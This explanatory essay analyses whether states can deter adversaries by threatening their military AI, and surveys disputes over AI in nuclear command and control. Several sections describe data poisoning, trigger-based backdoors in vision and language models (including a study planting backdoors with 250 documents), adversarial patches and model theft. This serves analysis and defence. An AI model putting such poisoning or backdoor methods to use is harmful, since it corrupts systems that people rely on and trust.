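# Deterrence by Threatening an Adversary's AI, and the Dispute over AI in Nuclear Command

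## Deterrence, nuclear command and strategic stability

Algorithmic deterrence means trying to discourage an adversary from some action by threatening to disrupt the AI systems it relies on. A state might threaten to disable those systems, feed them false information or destroy the computers they run on. It is an open question whether such threats can deter anyone. A second dispute is over whether war becomes more likely when states put AI into the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, advise leaders and transmit their orders. Both questions arise when the AI under threat serves a nuclear force.

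The term "algorithmic deterrence" is not standard, and some writers use similar phrases for deterrence carried out with AI, such as through faster weapons or better intelligence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, distinguishes AI as a means of deterrence from AI as its object, where the aim is to stop a rival from building or using military AI. Algorithmic deterrence as defined above fits neither category exactly, because the deterring state threatens the rival's AI, but the action it wants to prevent could be anything, including an invasion. Lonergan comes close to this idea in suggesting that a state might influence a rival by threatening the power supplies, data centres and chips behind its AI.

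### How a deterrent threat works

Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment does so by threatening harm in return. Suppose a state is preparing to seize an island from its neighbour, and its navy relies on an AI system to route fuel to the landing force. If the neighbour threatens to corrupt that system as soon as the fleet sails, that is deterrence by denial, because a landing without fuel will probably fail. If the neighbour instead threatens to shut down the software that runs the attacker's commercial ports, that is deterrence by punishment, because the landing might still succeed but the attacker would suffer economic damage.

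If the troops have already landed and the neighbour disrupts the ports until they leave, that is compellence, which aims to change behaviour that has already begun. Lonergan explains that compellence can include limited force, whereas in classic Western theory deterrence has failed once force is used. She adds that Russian strategists see more of a continuum across peace and war. They could therefore regard sabotage during a conflict as deterrence when American strategists would not.

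A deterrent threat depends on capability, credibility and communication. In the island case, the neighbour must have a way into the fuel-routing system (capability). The attacker must believe that the neighbour can and will use it (credibility), and must know which act would prompt the neighbour to do so (communication). Lonergan, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, adds reassurance. The attacker must believe that the neighbour will leave its software alone if the fleet stays in port, since otherwise it gains nothing by holding back. Deterrence depends on what the adversary perceives, so a threat that looks obvious to the state making it can still fail.

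Strategists also distinguish general deterrence, a standing threat against a whole class of behaviour, from immediate deterrence, which targets a particular act in a crisis. Scholars usually consider general deterrence easier. Lonergan suspects that AI may reverse this, by analogy with cyberspace, where great powers have struggled to deter malicious activity in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks.

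### What stability means between nuclear powers

Nuclear deterrence relies heavily on the threat of punishment, which requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines hidden at sea usually guarantee this ability. When both sides have it and trust it, neither gains much by firing first.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that war can still happen in a stable relationship, but only if someone deliberately chooses it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, use a wider definition, under which states must also have no incentive to build up their nuclear forces. The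 difference matters when judging a technology, because an AI tool that made submarines easier to find might give no state a reason to strike first but still lead states to build more submarines.

Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike once sensors confirm an incoming attack, before the warheads land. In *On the Precipice*, a study of the American nuclear command system, Hays (2026) compares it with two slower options: launching after the first detonations, which he calls launch under attack, and riding out the whole strike before answering. American plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately keeps its intentions vague. Launch on warning protects missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos. It also depends heavily on the warning being correct, and much of the worry about AI stems from that dependence.

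Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. According to Hays, the American AEHF communications satellites carry nuclear orders but mostly handle conventional traffic. An adversary that jammed them to slow a conventional campaign would also interfere with a nuclear link, and Washington might reasonably fear a nuclear attack.

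### Written rules and learned patterns

Automation in nuclear systems is decades old, and much of it follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. A rule-based missile detector might raise an alert when a heat source stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds and then moves along a ballistic path. After a false alarm, an engineer can find the rule responsible. With machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples, such as infrared images labelled "launch" or "no launch", and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. It then scores new images, often with a stated level of confidence. Developers don't specify the boundary between the two categories, and in a large model they can't easily work it out afterwards, which is known as the "black box" problem. A learned model can pick up patterns no engineer thought to specify, but it depends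 on its training examples. Horowitz notes that no large record of nuclear attacks exists, so developers would have to train a launch detector on simulated ones. Generative AI, the branch of machine learning behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces new text or images rather than a score.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and networks that warn of attack, support the decision on nuclear use and carry the orders. It must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, two demands that are in tension. In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. Hays traces the American chain through a hypothetical Russian first strike, as follows.

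*Sensing.* Infrared satellites will probably detect an attack first, from the heat of the rocket exhaust. Large ground radars, including sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, then track the missiles. Computers have done the initial sorting of sensor data since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network began processing radar returns. The Defense Support Program satellites, in orbit from 1970, used automated recognition to tell missile plumes from background clutter. Machine learning could better distinguish real launches from space debris or reflected sunlight, and the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated and sees room for AI in processing, verifying and presenting information.

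US officials look for confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before treating a detection as an attack. The Pentagon issued guidance to that effect after false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Officials then hold a series of conferences, first to examine the data and then, as evidence of an attack strengthens, to coordinate the response in a missile attack conference. An intercontinental missile may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes for the whole process, and a missile from a nearby submarine only minutes. People can overrule the warning system at this stage, as a Soviet duty officer did in 1983.

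Machine learning could merge many streams of data into one estimate faster than human staff can. The clearest public account of current practice is the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 specialists. The United States already uses rule-based AI to fuse data from several command centres for early warning, and is "likely exploring" machine learning. Hays describes a move from a few expensive satellites to large constellations, which will soon make fusion harder because their data will be more plentiful and of mixed quality. Much of the new equipment lacks the certification that nuclear systems normally require, and he leaves open how much weight its data should carry.

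*Advising.* The president confers over secure lines with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces. The discussion follows a script. Most of the options come from plans that people wrote in advance, though planners can adapt them to the crisis. AI might simulate how an adversary would respond to each move, or identify an option that the staff had overlooked. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays finds, however, that the United States has not explicitly decided, as a matter of policy, to use AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Federation's workshop could not establish whether generative AI was under consideration.

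In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card kept on or near him. Hays describes no automation of this decision. A machine could make it only by replacing the president, and Cotton's statement committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop".

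*Transmitting the order.* The Pentagon's command centre turns the launch decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and sends it simultaneously by radio, by satellite and from aircraft trailing long antennas whose signals can reach submerged submarines. Crews authenticate the message, and two people must act before anything launches. A human has to start the process, but Horowitz observes that the system then delivers the order to commanders in the field automatically. The Soviet Union went further with its Perimeter system. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. Neither system used machine learning, which could help with transmission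 by detecting intrusions and rerouting messages around jammed channels.

Some of that defensive work is under way. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp cite AI for NC3 cybersecurity as one example of continuing progress, but judge that nuclear operations as a whole are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Old equipment is part of the reason, and participants in the Federation's workshop thought much of the American system was too outdated to support AI in operations any time soon. According to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, Admiral Richard Correll, the current STRATCOM commander, has listed NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI as parallel efforts, which leaves open whether the modernised NC3 will include AI.

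*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an article in The New Republic, gives a more alarmed account. It draws on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements to describe AI entering "left of launch" systems, which try to predict a missile launch and identify what could be degraded to prevent it. The article is polemical, but it does not necessarily contradict Scharre and Depp, because this kind of prediction happens in intelligence and missile defence, before the chain just described. AI could therefore influence what leaders believe about an imminent attack even if the formal command system barely changes.

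### Which use of AI is in dispute

People who argue about "AI in nuclear command" often mean different things by it, from software that predicts when a pump will fail to a machine that fires missiles. It helps to distinguish four uses: maintenance, warning, decision support and launch authority.

There is little dispute about using AI in nuclear weapons maintenance, which the workshop participants agreed carried little risk and could make the weapons safer. There is also little dispute that AI should not have launch authority. The Federation of American Scientists recommended placing it off limits, and Hays puts AI-directed strikes without human authorisation in his highest category of risk.

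Early warning is harder to classify by risk. Workshop participants counted it among the low-stakes uses, but they had in mind the rule-based fusion already in service, and they grew more worried once generative AI came up. Hays rates automated threat assessment as high risk when an opaque model drives a decision to launch on warning and leaves less time for human thought. These positions are compatible because "AI in early warning" covers both a program that cleans up radar returns for an analyst and a model used to inform the president that an attack is under way. An argument against the second use has little bearing on the first.

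I expect most of the real disagreement to remain over decision support, because a person still makes the choice but the machine may have shaped everything that person sees. The workshop treated it as one of the riskier uses. Some participants hoped that AI would give leaders more time to decide, while others feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions. Their general test was whether an application has clear measures of success, real data to learn from and a human able to check the output. Predicting a pump failure meets all three criteria, but there is almost no real data for forecasting how a frightened adversary will interpret a missile alert, and in a crisis nobody may have time to check the forecast.

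## Ways to disable or mislead an adversary's AI

To threaten an adversary's AI, a state needs a way to disable or mislead it. Suppose the state planning to seize the island flies drones over it and uses an AI model to search the images for the neighbour's armoured vehicles. The neighbour could corrupt the model's training images, disguise its vehicles so that the trained model misses them, steal or alter the model, or cut off the chips, power and networks that the model depends on.

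In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova (2026) groups attacks on AI by whether they target data, algorithms or computing power. The data category includes both corrupting a training set, which requires access long before a war, and disguising a tank, which may take only paint.

### Corrupting the training data

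Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later makes mistakes. An invader training its drones to recognise a neighbour's armoured vehicles needs a huge number of pictures, in varied light and from many angles, and its developers can't check every one by eye. Three researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how an adversary could exploit this without hacking anything. In peacetime, the neighbour paints a red star on every armoured vehicle that the drones are likely to photograph, and the model learns to identify the vehicles by their stars. When war comes, the neighbour removes the stars, and the model fails to recognise the vehicles.

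A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The model works normally until a particular trigger, such as a marking on a turret, makes it malfunction. The invader would see good results in testing and have no reason to suspect anything.

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write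 normally until a prompt included the trigger, and then produce nonsense.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make big models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share. The same held when they gave existing models extra training, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

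The experiment does not show that 250 pictures would ruin a classified vehicle detector, because it used language models and imitated training on public web text, to which anyone can contribute. If the invader trains its model on images from its own drones and keeps them on a closed network, the neighbour must break in, recruit an insider or change what the drones photograph. Anthropic, in its own account of the study, says that getting material into the training set was already the attacker's main difficulty, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

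An experiment at the Dutch research organisation TNO comes closer to the drone example. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues assembled 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled the vehicles in them as military trucks, so that the patch would make a detector classify vehicles as military trucks. When they poisoned 20 per cent of the images, the patch worked at most 10 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, it worked up to 52.2 per cent of the time, but the detector's accuracy score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, which a competent tester would notice. The detectors also misidentified many vehicles that had no patch, so some of the apparent success probably came from the wrong labels alone.

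These figures look much less favourable to an attacker than the 250 documents, but the dataset was so small that 20 per cent of it is fewer than 300 images. The TNO experiment can't show whether poisoning a much larger military dataset would take the same share of images or roughly the same number. Liezenga and colleagues also warn that militaries increasingly build on public datasets and ready-made models, which would give the neighbour a way to tamper with the invader's AI even if the invader guards its own images well.

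Poisoning lasts until someone discovers it. At first, the invader might notice only that its drones keep missing tanks, which could have many innocent causes. To repair the model, its developers would have to find and remove the poisoned images, then retrain it.

### Deceiving a working model

In an evasion attack, the neighbour changes the model's input rather than the model itself. If the invader trained the model on tanks in desert camouflage, the neighbour might repaint its tanks in woodland colours. A more refined method exploits the patterns that a model has learned. In a well-known demonstration, researchers changed the colours in a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to see, and an image-recognition model labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The neighbour can't normally edit an image inside the invader's drone, so it would have to print a misleading pattern and attach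 it to the tank.

Recent outdoor tests of this method have produced conflicting results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns to fool a detector whose inner workings they knew completely. A pattern printed on a poster-sized sheet and laid on a car's roof cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its usual level. Patterns placed around the car worked better than roof patterns in simulation, but worse outdoors. If the neighbour relied on simulation, it could therefore choose the less effective disguise.

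Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, got a weaker result. They designed decals using two models and also tested them on others, which is closer to the neighbour's likely position. In simulation, the decals hardly affected any object detector more than a control patch of the same size did, so most of the apparent success against detectors came from covering part of the vehicle. The printed decals had no detectable effect outdoors, but that test could only rule out success rates above 13.3 per cent. The simulated rate was 12.1 per cent, so a small real effect remains possible.

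The invader may not know it has been deceived, because a missed tank looks like empty ground. The deception ends when the neighbour removes the disguise or the invader retrains the model on pictures of disguised vehicles. A second sensor, such as radar, could expose a tank that paint hides from a camera. The neighbour can also attack the sensors, by dazzling cameras or sending false signals. Experts Kunertova consulted listed blinding surveillance sensors among the most likely attacks on military AI. Using the same methods against sensors that warn of nuclear attack would be far more dangerous.

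### Stealing or altering the model

The neighbour could also try to steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, by hacking the developer's network, recruiting an employee or capturing a drone with the model on board. Even without the weights, it could build an approximate copy by driving different vehicles into view and watching which ones provoke a response.

The invader's model still works after it is stolen, but the neighbour can now test disguises on a copy. This would give the neighbour the knowledge that Woo and Lee assumed in their experiment. According to the Modern War Institute article, such probing may also let an adversary infer whether a particular picture was in the training data, and so learn that the other side has secretly photographed a new weapon.

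If the neighbour gains enough access to change the model's weights, it can degrade the model or insert a backdoor. The invader would see much the same symptoms as with poisoned data, but it could recover more quickly by reinstalling a clean copy, if it had kept one, and fixing the security hole the neighbour used.

An AI model can have weaknesses from the start. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, explains that developers can't simply patch them as they would ordinary software, because they arise from how the model draws conclusions from data. Training a model to resist one deception can leave it open to another. But attackers have trouble finding flaws in a system they rarely see, so Hoffman expects them to break in long before any conflict, perhaps while the system is still under development.

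AI models are getting better at hacking, which makes such break-ins easier. But Kunertova, writing in March 2026, notes that a cyberattack on military AI requires prior intelligence about which datasets and processing centres to target, and that its effects can be hard to assess in real time. The neighbour might use a hacking tool to find a flaw in the invader's server software without learning which of the invader's models will fly on the day, or whether a tampered version will miss tanks in fog. The invader can also use such tools to find and fix flaws first. The neighbour should expect more ways to break in, but not necessarily more predictable results.

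### Cutting off chips, power and networks

Every model needs working hardware. If the drones send their images to a distant data centre for analysis, the neighbour can jam the radio link, cut the centre's cables, or sabotage its electricity or cooling. The invader will notice at once because the identifications stop arriving. Service can return when the jamming stops, but a wrecked data centre may stay out of use until the owner replaces specialised chips that are in short supply.

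If the model runs on a chip inside the drone, jamming the link won't stop it from spotting tanks, though it may stop the drone from reporting them. The neighbour would have to shoot the drone down or burn out its electronics. In an opinion piece for the defence outlet C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro, a former Pentagon information-warfare researcher, claims that high-power microwave weapons can burn out a drone's electronics from about three miles away. He also argues that data centres are fragile because their pumps and valves usually lack protection.

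Participants in Kunertova's research judged computing power the least vulnerable part of military AI and people the most vulnerable, because people fall for phishing and lose skills they no longer practise. They rated using a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics as the least probable and most escalatory response.

### Which attacks suit a threat

Four properties of an attack matter if the neighbour wants to threaten it as well as carry it out. The neighbour must be able to predict the effect, and the invader must be able to see it. If the neighbour can reverse the damage, it can offer to stop in return for restraint. If it can repeat the attack, the invader can't absorb one attack and carry on. The ratings below are rough judgements about the drone example.

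| Route | Predictable effect | Visible effect | Reversibility | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning training data | Low | Low: resembles ordinary error | Low: the owner must retrain | Low once the owner checks its data |
| Disguising vehicles | Low to medium | Low: the owner doesn't know what it missed | High: remove the disguise | Medium, until the owner retrains |
| Altering the model | Medium, if tested on a copy | Medium: depends on the change | High, if a clean copy exists | Low once the owner closes the hole |
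| Jamming the data link | High, if the model relies on the link | High | High | High while the jammer is in range |
| Destroying chips or power | High | High | Low | Medium: each strike needs a target within reach |

Jamming and destruction make the best threats, but they work against any computer, not just those running AI. Attacks that exploit how models learn are much harder to use as threats because their effects are uncertain and often invisible. They may also stop working once the threatening state reveals them.

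### American and Chinese writing on countering AI

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the training data of adversaries' military AI in peacetime. He considers a compromised engineer on the adversary's side the surest method. He concedes that poisoning would only make misidentification more likely, but he thinks an adversary that stopped trusting its targeting software might return to slower human decisions. He also warns that American forces rely on commercial, open-source and foreign data that an adversary could poison in return, and that an adversary whose corrupted system killed civilians might blame Washington.

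Conti's plan depends on secrecy, so it could hardly deter a war, though it could help win one. De Caro wants an open doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China, modelled on the foil strips that blinded German radar in the Second World War. One of his weaker ideas is to give weapons ambiguous names to clutter an adversary's searches. He offers no evidence that this would mislead a model trained on drone images.

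English-language readers learn about Chinese thinking mostly from outside analysts. According to Defense One (2025), the People's Liberation Army has a programme of "counter-AI warfare" aimed at data, algorithms and computing power, the same three targets that Kunertova uses. Its troops practise changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and feeding junk or poisoned data to an opponent. The programme fits an older Chinese concept, "systems destruction warfare", which Stokes (2024) describes in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* as attacking the links between American forces instead of destroying the forces ship by ship. A separate article in War on the Rocks reports that Chinese strategists are interested in using AI to paralyse an opponent's networks, and urges the United States to prepare to do the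 same to China. These accounts describe using such capabilities to win a war and contain little about using them to prevent one.

### Defence and recovery

The invader can do a good deal to protect its drones before a war. It can record where each training image came from, restrict who can change the dataset, screen the images for poison and test the finished model against known tricks. Liezenga and colleagues built a screening program that learns what ordinary pictures look like and flags any picture with an odd region. On their military images, it ranked a poisoned picture as more suspicious than a clean one about 94 per cent of the time. But the program looks for visible patches, so it would probably miss a red star that the neighbour had painted on every tank.

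During a war, recovery depends on having a backup, such as a second model trained on different data or a radar that doesn't share the camera's weaknesses. Kunertova recommends that NATO maintain secondary systems and rehearse using them. Retraining fixes a known fault, but it takes time and needs new, trustworthy images, which may be scarce during an invasion. The invader must also realise that its AI is under attack, and Kunertova warns that interference with a complex AI system can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary breakdown.

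The simplest fallback is for people to search the images themselves. They would be slower, and do it badly if they had stopped practising. The Chinese drills that Defense One describes include teaching troops to recognise when their own machines are wrong. If the invader's analysts can still find most of the tanks within a few hours, the neighbour's attack delays the invader but may not stop the landing.

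## Why a threat against AI is hard to make credible

Even if the neighbour finds a way to ruin the landing, it may not deter the invasion, because deterrence depends on what the invader believes before its fleet sails. An invader that doesn't know about the flaw in its fuel-routing software has no reason to stay in port, but if it knows exactly what the flaw is, it can repair it.

### When a threat deters

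Let p be the invader's estimate of the probability that the neighbour's attack will work, L the invader's loss if it does, and G the invader's gain if it doesn't. The invader holds back when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

The left side is the expected loss from sailing, and the right side is the expected gain. This is equivalent to p > G / (G + L), so the threat must be more convincing when the island is more valuable.

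In an example with invented numbers, the island is worth 10 to the invader and a failed landing would mean a loss of 20, so the threshold is 10/30, or one third. The neighbour has secretly found a flaw in the fuel-routing AI, and an attack through it would work with probability 0.6. If the invader knew this and couldn't repair the flaw, it would stay in port, because sailing would bring an expected loss of 8. But the invader doesn't know about the flaw, so its decision depends on what the neighbour tells it.

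| What the neighbour reveals | Invader's estimate (p) | Expected result of sailing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 | Sails |
| Exactly what the flaw is | 0.1, after the repair | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 | Sails |
| That it can disrupt the landing, without saying how | 0.4 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 | Stays in port |

Only a threat that doesn't identify the flaw can deter the invader, and only if the invader believes it without proof. If the neighbour keeps quiet, the invader sails, probably into disaster. Explaining the flaw would let the invader fix it and sail anyway, leaving the neighbour without its weapon.

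The estimate p has to cover the neighbour's will as well as its ability, since the neighbour might have a working attack but be too afraid of retaliation to use it. The condition also assumes that staying in port has no downside, which is true only if the neighbour provides the reassurance that Lonergan requires.

The numbers above are for deterrence by denial. Under deterrence by punishment, the invader still gains the island, so L is the damage minus the island's value. The neighbour would have to inflict damage worth 30 to match the deterrent effect of a failed landing that costs the invader 20.

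### Secrets that lose their value when told

A state that describes a cyberattack in enough detail to convince the target also gives the target enough detail to block it. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the security flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. If the state leaves the detail out, the target can't distinguish the threat from a bluff. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, the political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) call this dilemma the cyber commitment problem and conclude that cyber operations are "far better suited for winning than warning".

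Nuclear weapons are different, the paper argues, because knowing about a missile doesn't stop it from destroying a city. Soviet leaders could parade their missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and lose little by it. The paper is mainly concerned with hacking against nuclear command, where a hidden advantage is far more dangerous than in a fuel-routing program, but the commitment problem is the same in both cases.

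The problem of making a secret capability credible predates computer hacking. Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) recounts how the United States learned to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept it secret. When a spy ring exposed this, the Soviets adopted countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. Green and Long describe three options for a state with such a capability: conceal it, which deters nobody; claim to have it, and probably not be believed; or demonstrate it, and risk teaching the adversary how to defeat it.

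In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the adversary can counter it. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration wanted to expose Soviet lies about the incident, so it disclosed that it could listen to Soviet air-defence radio. The ability was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist the expensive changes needed to stop the eavesdropping. According to East German intelligence, the United States also had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems. Green and Long suggest that Washington kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

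### What changes when the target is AI

The commitment problem is worst when the target can repair a flaw quickly, but developers can't simply patch a trained model, as Hoffman explained. Suppose that three days before the planned landing, the neighbour reveals that a painted pattern hides tanks from the invader's drones. If retraining takes weeks and the disclosure lowers p only from 0.6 to 0.4, the invader still stays in port.

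Gartzke and Lindsay allow for a similar exception. An attacker with implants hidden in hardware that the target can't reach in time could reveal them to extract concessions. But even if the invader can't repair its model in time, it could escape the threat by putting analysts back on the drone footage or postponing the landing until the developers have fixed it. A postponement would give the neighbour a few weeks, which may be valuable but is much less than lasting deterrence.

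AI can also learn from attacks against it, which makes matters worse for the neighbour. Whyte (2020), in *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects*, examines how AI affects the American strategy of persistent engagement, in which US cyber forces constantly confront adversaries inside networks to shape their behaviour. He argues that the more often one side applies this pressure, the more examples the other side's AI has to learn from. If the neighbour fools the invader's drones as a warning, it also gives the invader pictures of the trick to use in training.

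In Gartzke and Lindsay's account, an attacker that reveals a flaw can no longer exploit it. Whyte's argument implies that revealing the flaw may also make related attacks harder, but he offers this as theory and doesn't measure how quickly defenders learn from a revealed flaw. Hoffman notes that training a model against one deception can leave it vulnerable to another, which suggests that the attacker would still have ways to deceive the model but would have to keep finding new ones.

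### Sabotage, accident or someone else

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. The neighbour can see whose fleet is approaching its island, but to deter a covert cyberattack, it must be able to identify the culprit. The invader has an attribution problem too. If its fuel-routing system fails and it blames a contractor or a different rival, it won't connect the failure with its own preparations for war.

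Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that the US government can generally identify who is behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. Between two governments, a threat might register as long as the target privately knows who is responsible. Public proof matters more when the victim wants allies to support its retaliation, so an attack the neighbour can deny is safer to carry out. That makes the threat more believable, but denying the attack also obscures the message. The neighbour could privately admit responsibility to the invader, but the invader might publish the admission.

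Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that sell AI security, want the United States to declare how it would respond to the theft or sabotage of American AI. They argue that an adversary might now reasonably consider the risk acceptable, and that a clear policy would make threats against American AI less credible by making them riskier to carry out. But they warn that publicly naming certain AI systems as strategic could show adversaries where to strike.

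Even when the invader detects an intruder, it may not recognise an attack. Whyte observes that investigators can rarely tell espionage from preparation for sabotage, and that tampering with AI may look even less aggressive than espionage. For example, an attacker might slowly increase the traffic to certain machines at quiet hours until an AI security system learns to treat it as normal. It might also send decoy vehicles on manoeuvres to give the other side's analysts a false picture of how the attacker's forces usually deploy. The invader would be unlikely to see either as a warning.

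AI also fails without being sabotaged. Suppose a sabotaged model fails in 60 per cent of exercises and an untouched one in 20 per cent, and that the invader initially sees a 10 per cent chance of sabotage. After one failure, by Bayes' rule, it should raise that estimate only to 25 per cent. If an untouched model failed just 2 per cent of the time, the same failure would raise the estimate to about 77 per cent. The neighbour can therefore send a clearer warning by sabotaging a reliable system than an experimental one that often fails.

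The invader could also mistake an ordinary bug for an attack. If a bug stops the fuel-routing system while the fleet is still in port, the invader may decide that the neighbour has attacked even though it held back, and it then has less reason to keep doing so. Whyte asks how defenders can know that their AI is intact once poisoning becomes common. Such general doubt could strengthen deterrence by raising p before the neighbour has threatened anything, but the invader wouldn't learn from it which act to avoid.

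The neighbour is also unsure what its attack will do. In Woo and Lee's experiment, the disguise that worked better in simulation did worse outdoors. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's later article in *Article Review 145*, adds that a secret weapon may work poorly, or not at all, if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. The neighbour could reduce this uncertainty by testing its attack on the invader's live systems, but every test risks discovery. An invader that understands this may discount the threat even when the neighbour believes it.

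### Ways to convince the target

In the worked example, an unspecific threat raised the invader's estimate of the attack's chance of success to 0.4. Gartzke and Lindsay are sceptical of this solution because they think ambiguity doesn't deter by itself, though it lets a weak state pass for a strong one and gain some deterrence by association. The invader has to guess which kind of state it faces. If a genuine threatener's attack works with probability 0.6 and a bluffer's with probability 0.1, the invader's estimate reaches 0.4 only if it thinks the threat is 60 per cent likely to be genuine. It will sail if it puts that likelihood below about 47 per cent. Since anyone can make a vague threat, a state with no record of successful cyberattacks would struggle to convince the invader that its threat is even that likely to be genuine.

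A state with such a record has a better chance. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrence when Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's intelligence leaks revealed what its hackers could do. But American officials wanted neither disclosure, and both compromised methods that had taken years to develop. Gartzke and Lindsay expect such a reputation to support general deterrence more than deterrence in a particular crisis. Lonergan suspects that general deterrence is the harder of the two to achieve with AI, so it is uncertain how much a reputation would help in the island case.

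The neighbour could instead demonstrate the effect of its attack and hide the method. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Soviet intelligence learn that stealth worked while feeding it false information about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Green and Long say only that the disclosure may have strengthened deterrence, which is hard to verify. Holmes, too, thinks states can reveal what a weapon does while concealing its technical details.

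It would be harder to reveal an attack on AI without helping the adversary defend against it. The neighbour might make the invader's drones label a tank column as a line of buses, then tell the invader to check the footage. The footage would prove that the attack worked, but the invader could also study it. The Soviets still had to solve a difficult engineering problem after they knew that stealth aircraft existed, whereas the invader might only have to add a radar or retrain its model.

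Wilner, Babb and Davis (2021), in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence*, found a similar problem in interviews with specialists about using AI for deterrence. They call for research into an AI equivalent of an open nuclear test, which would prove a capability without undermining it. The interviews mostly concerned uses such as surveillance and border security, so the findings apply to threats against AI only by analogy.

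A demonstration would weaken the threat less if the neighbour had several means of attack. If it has n independent ways to disrupt the landing and each works with probability q, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With three ways at 0.3 each, the probability is about 0.66. The neighbour could reveal one, lose it, and still have a 0.51 probability of disrupting the landing, well above the threshold of one third. If it revealed and lost a second, the probability would fall to 0.3 and the invader would sail. This fits Green and Long's finding that states are more willing to reveal capabilities they can replace.

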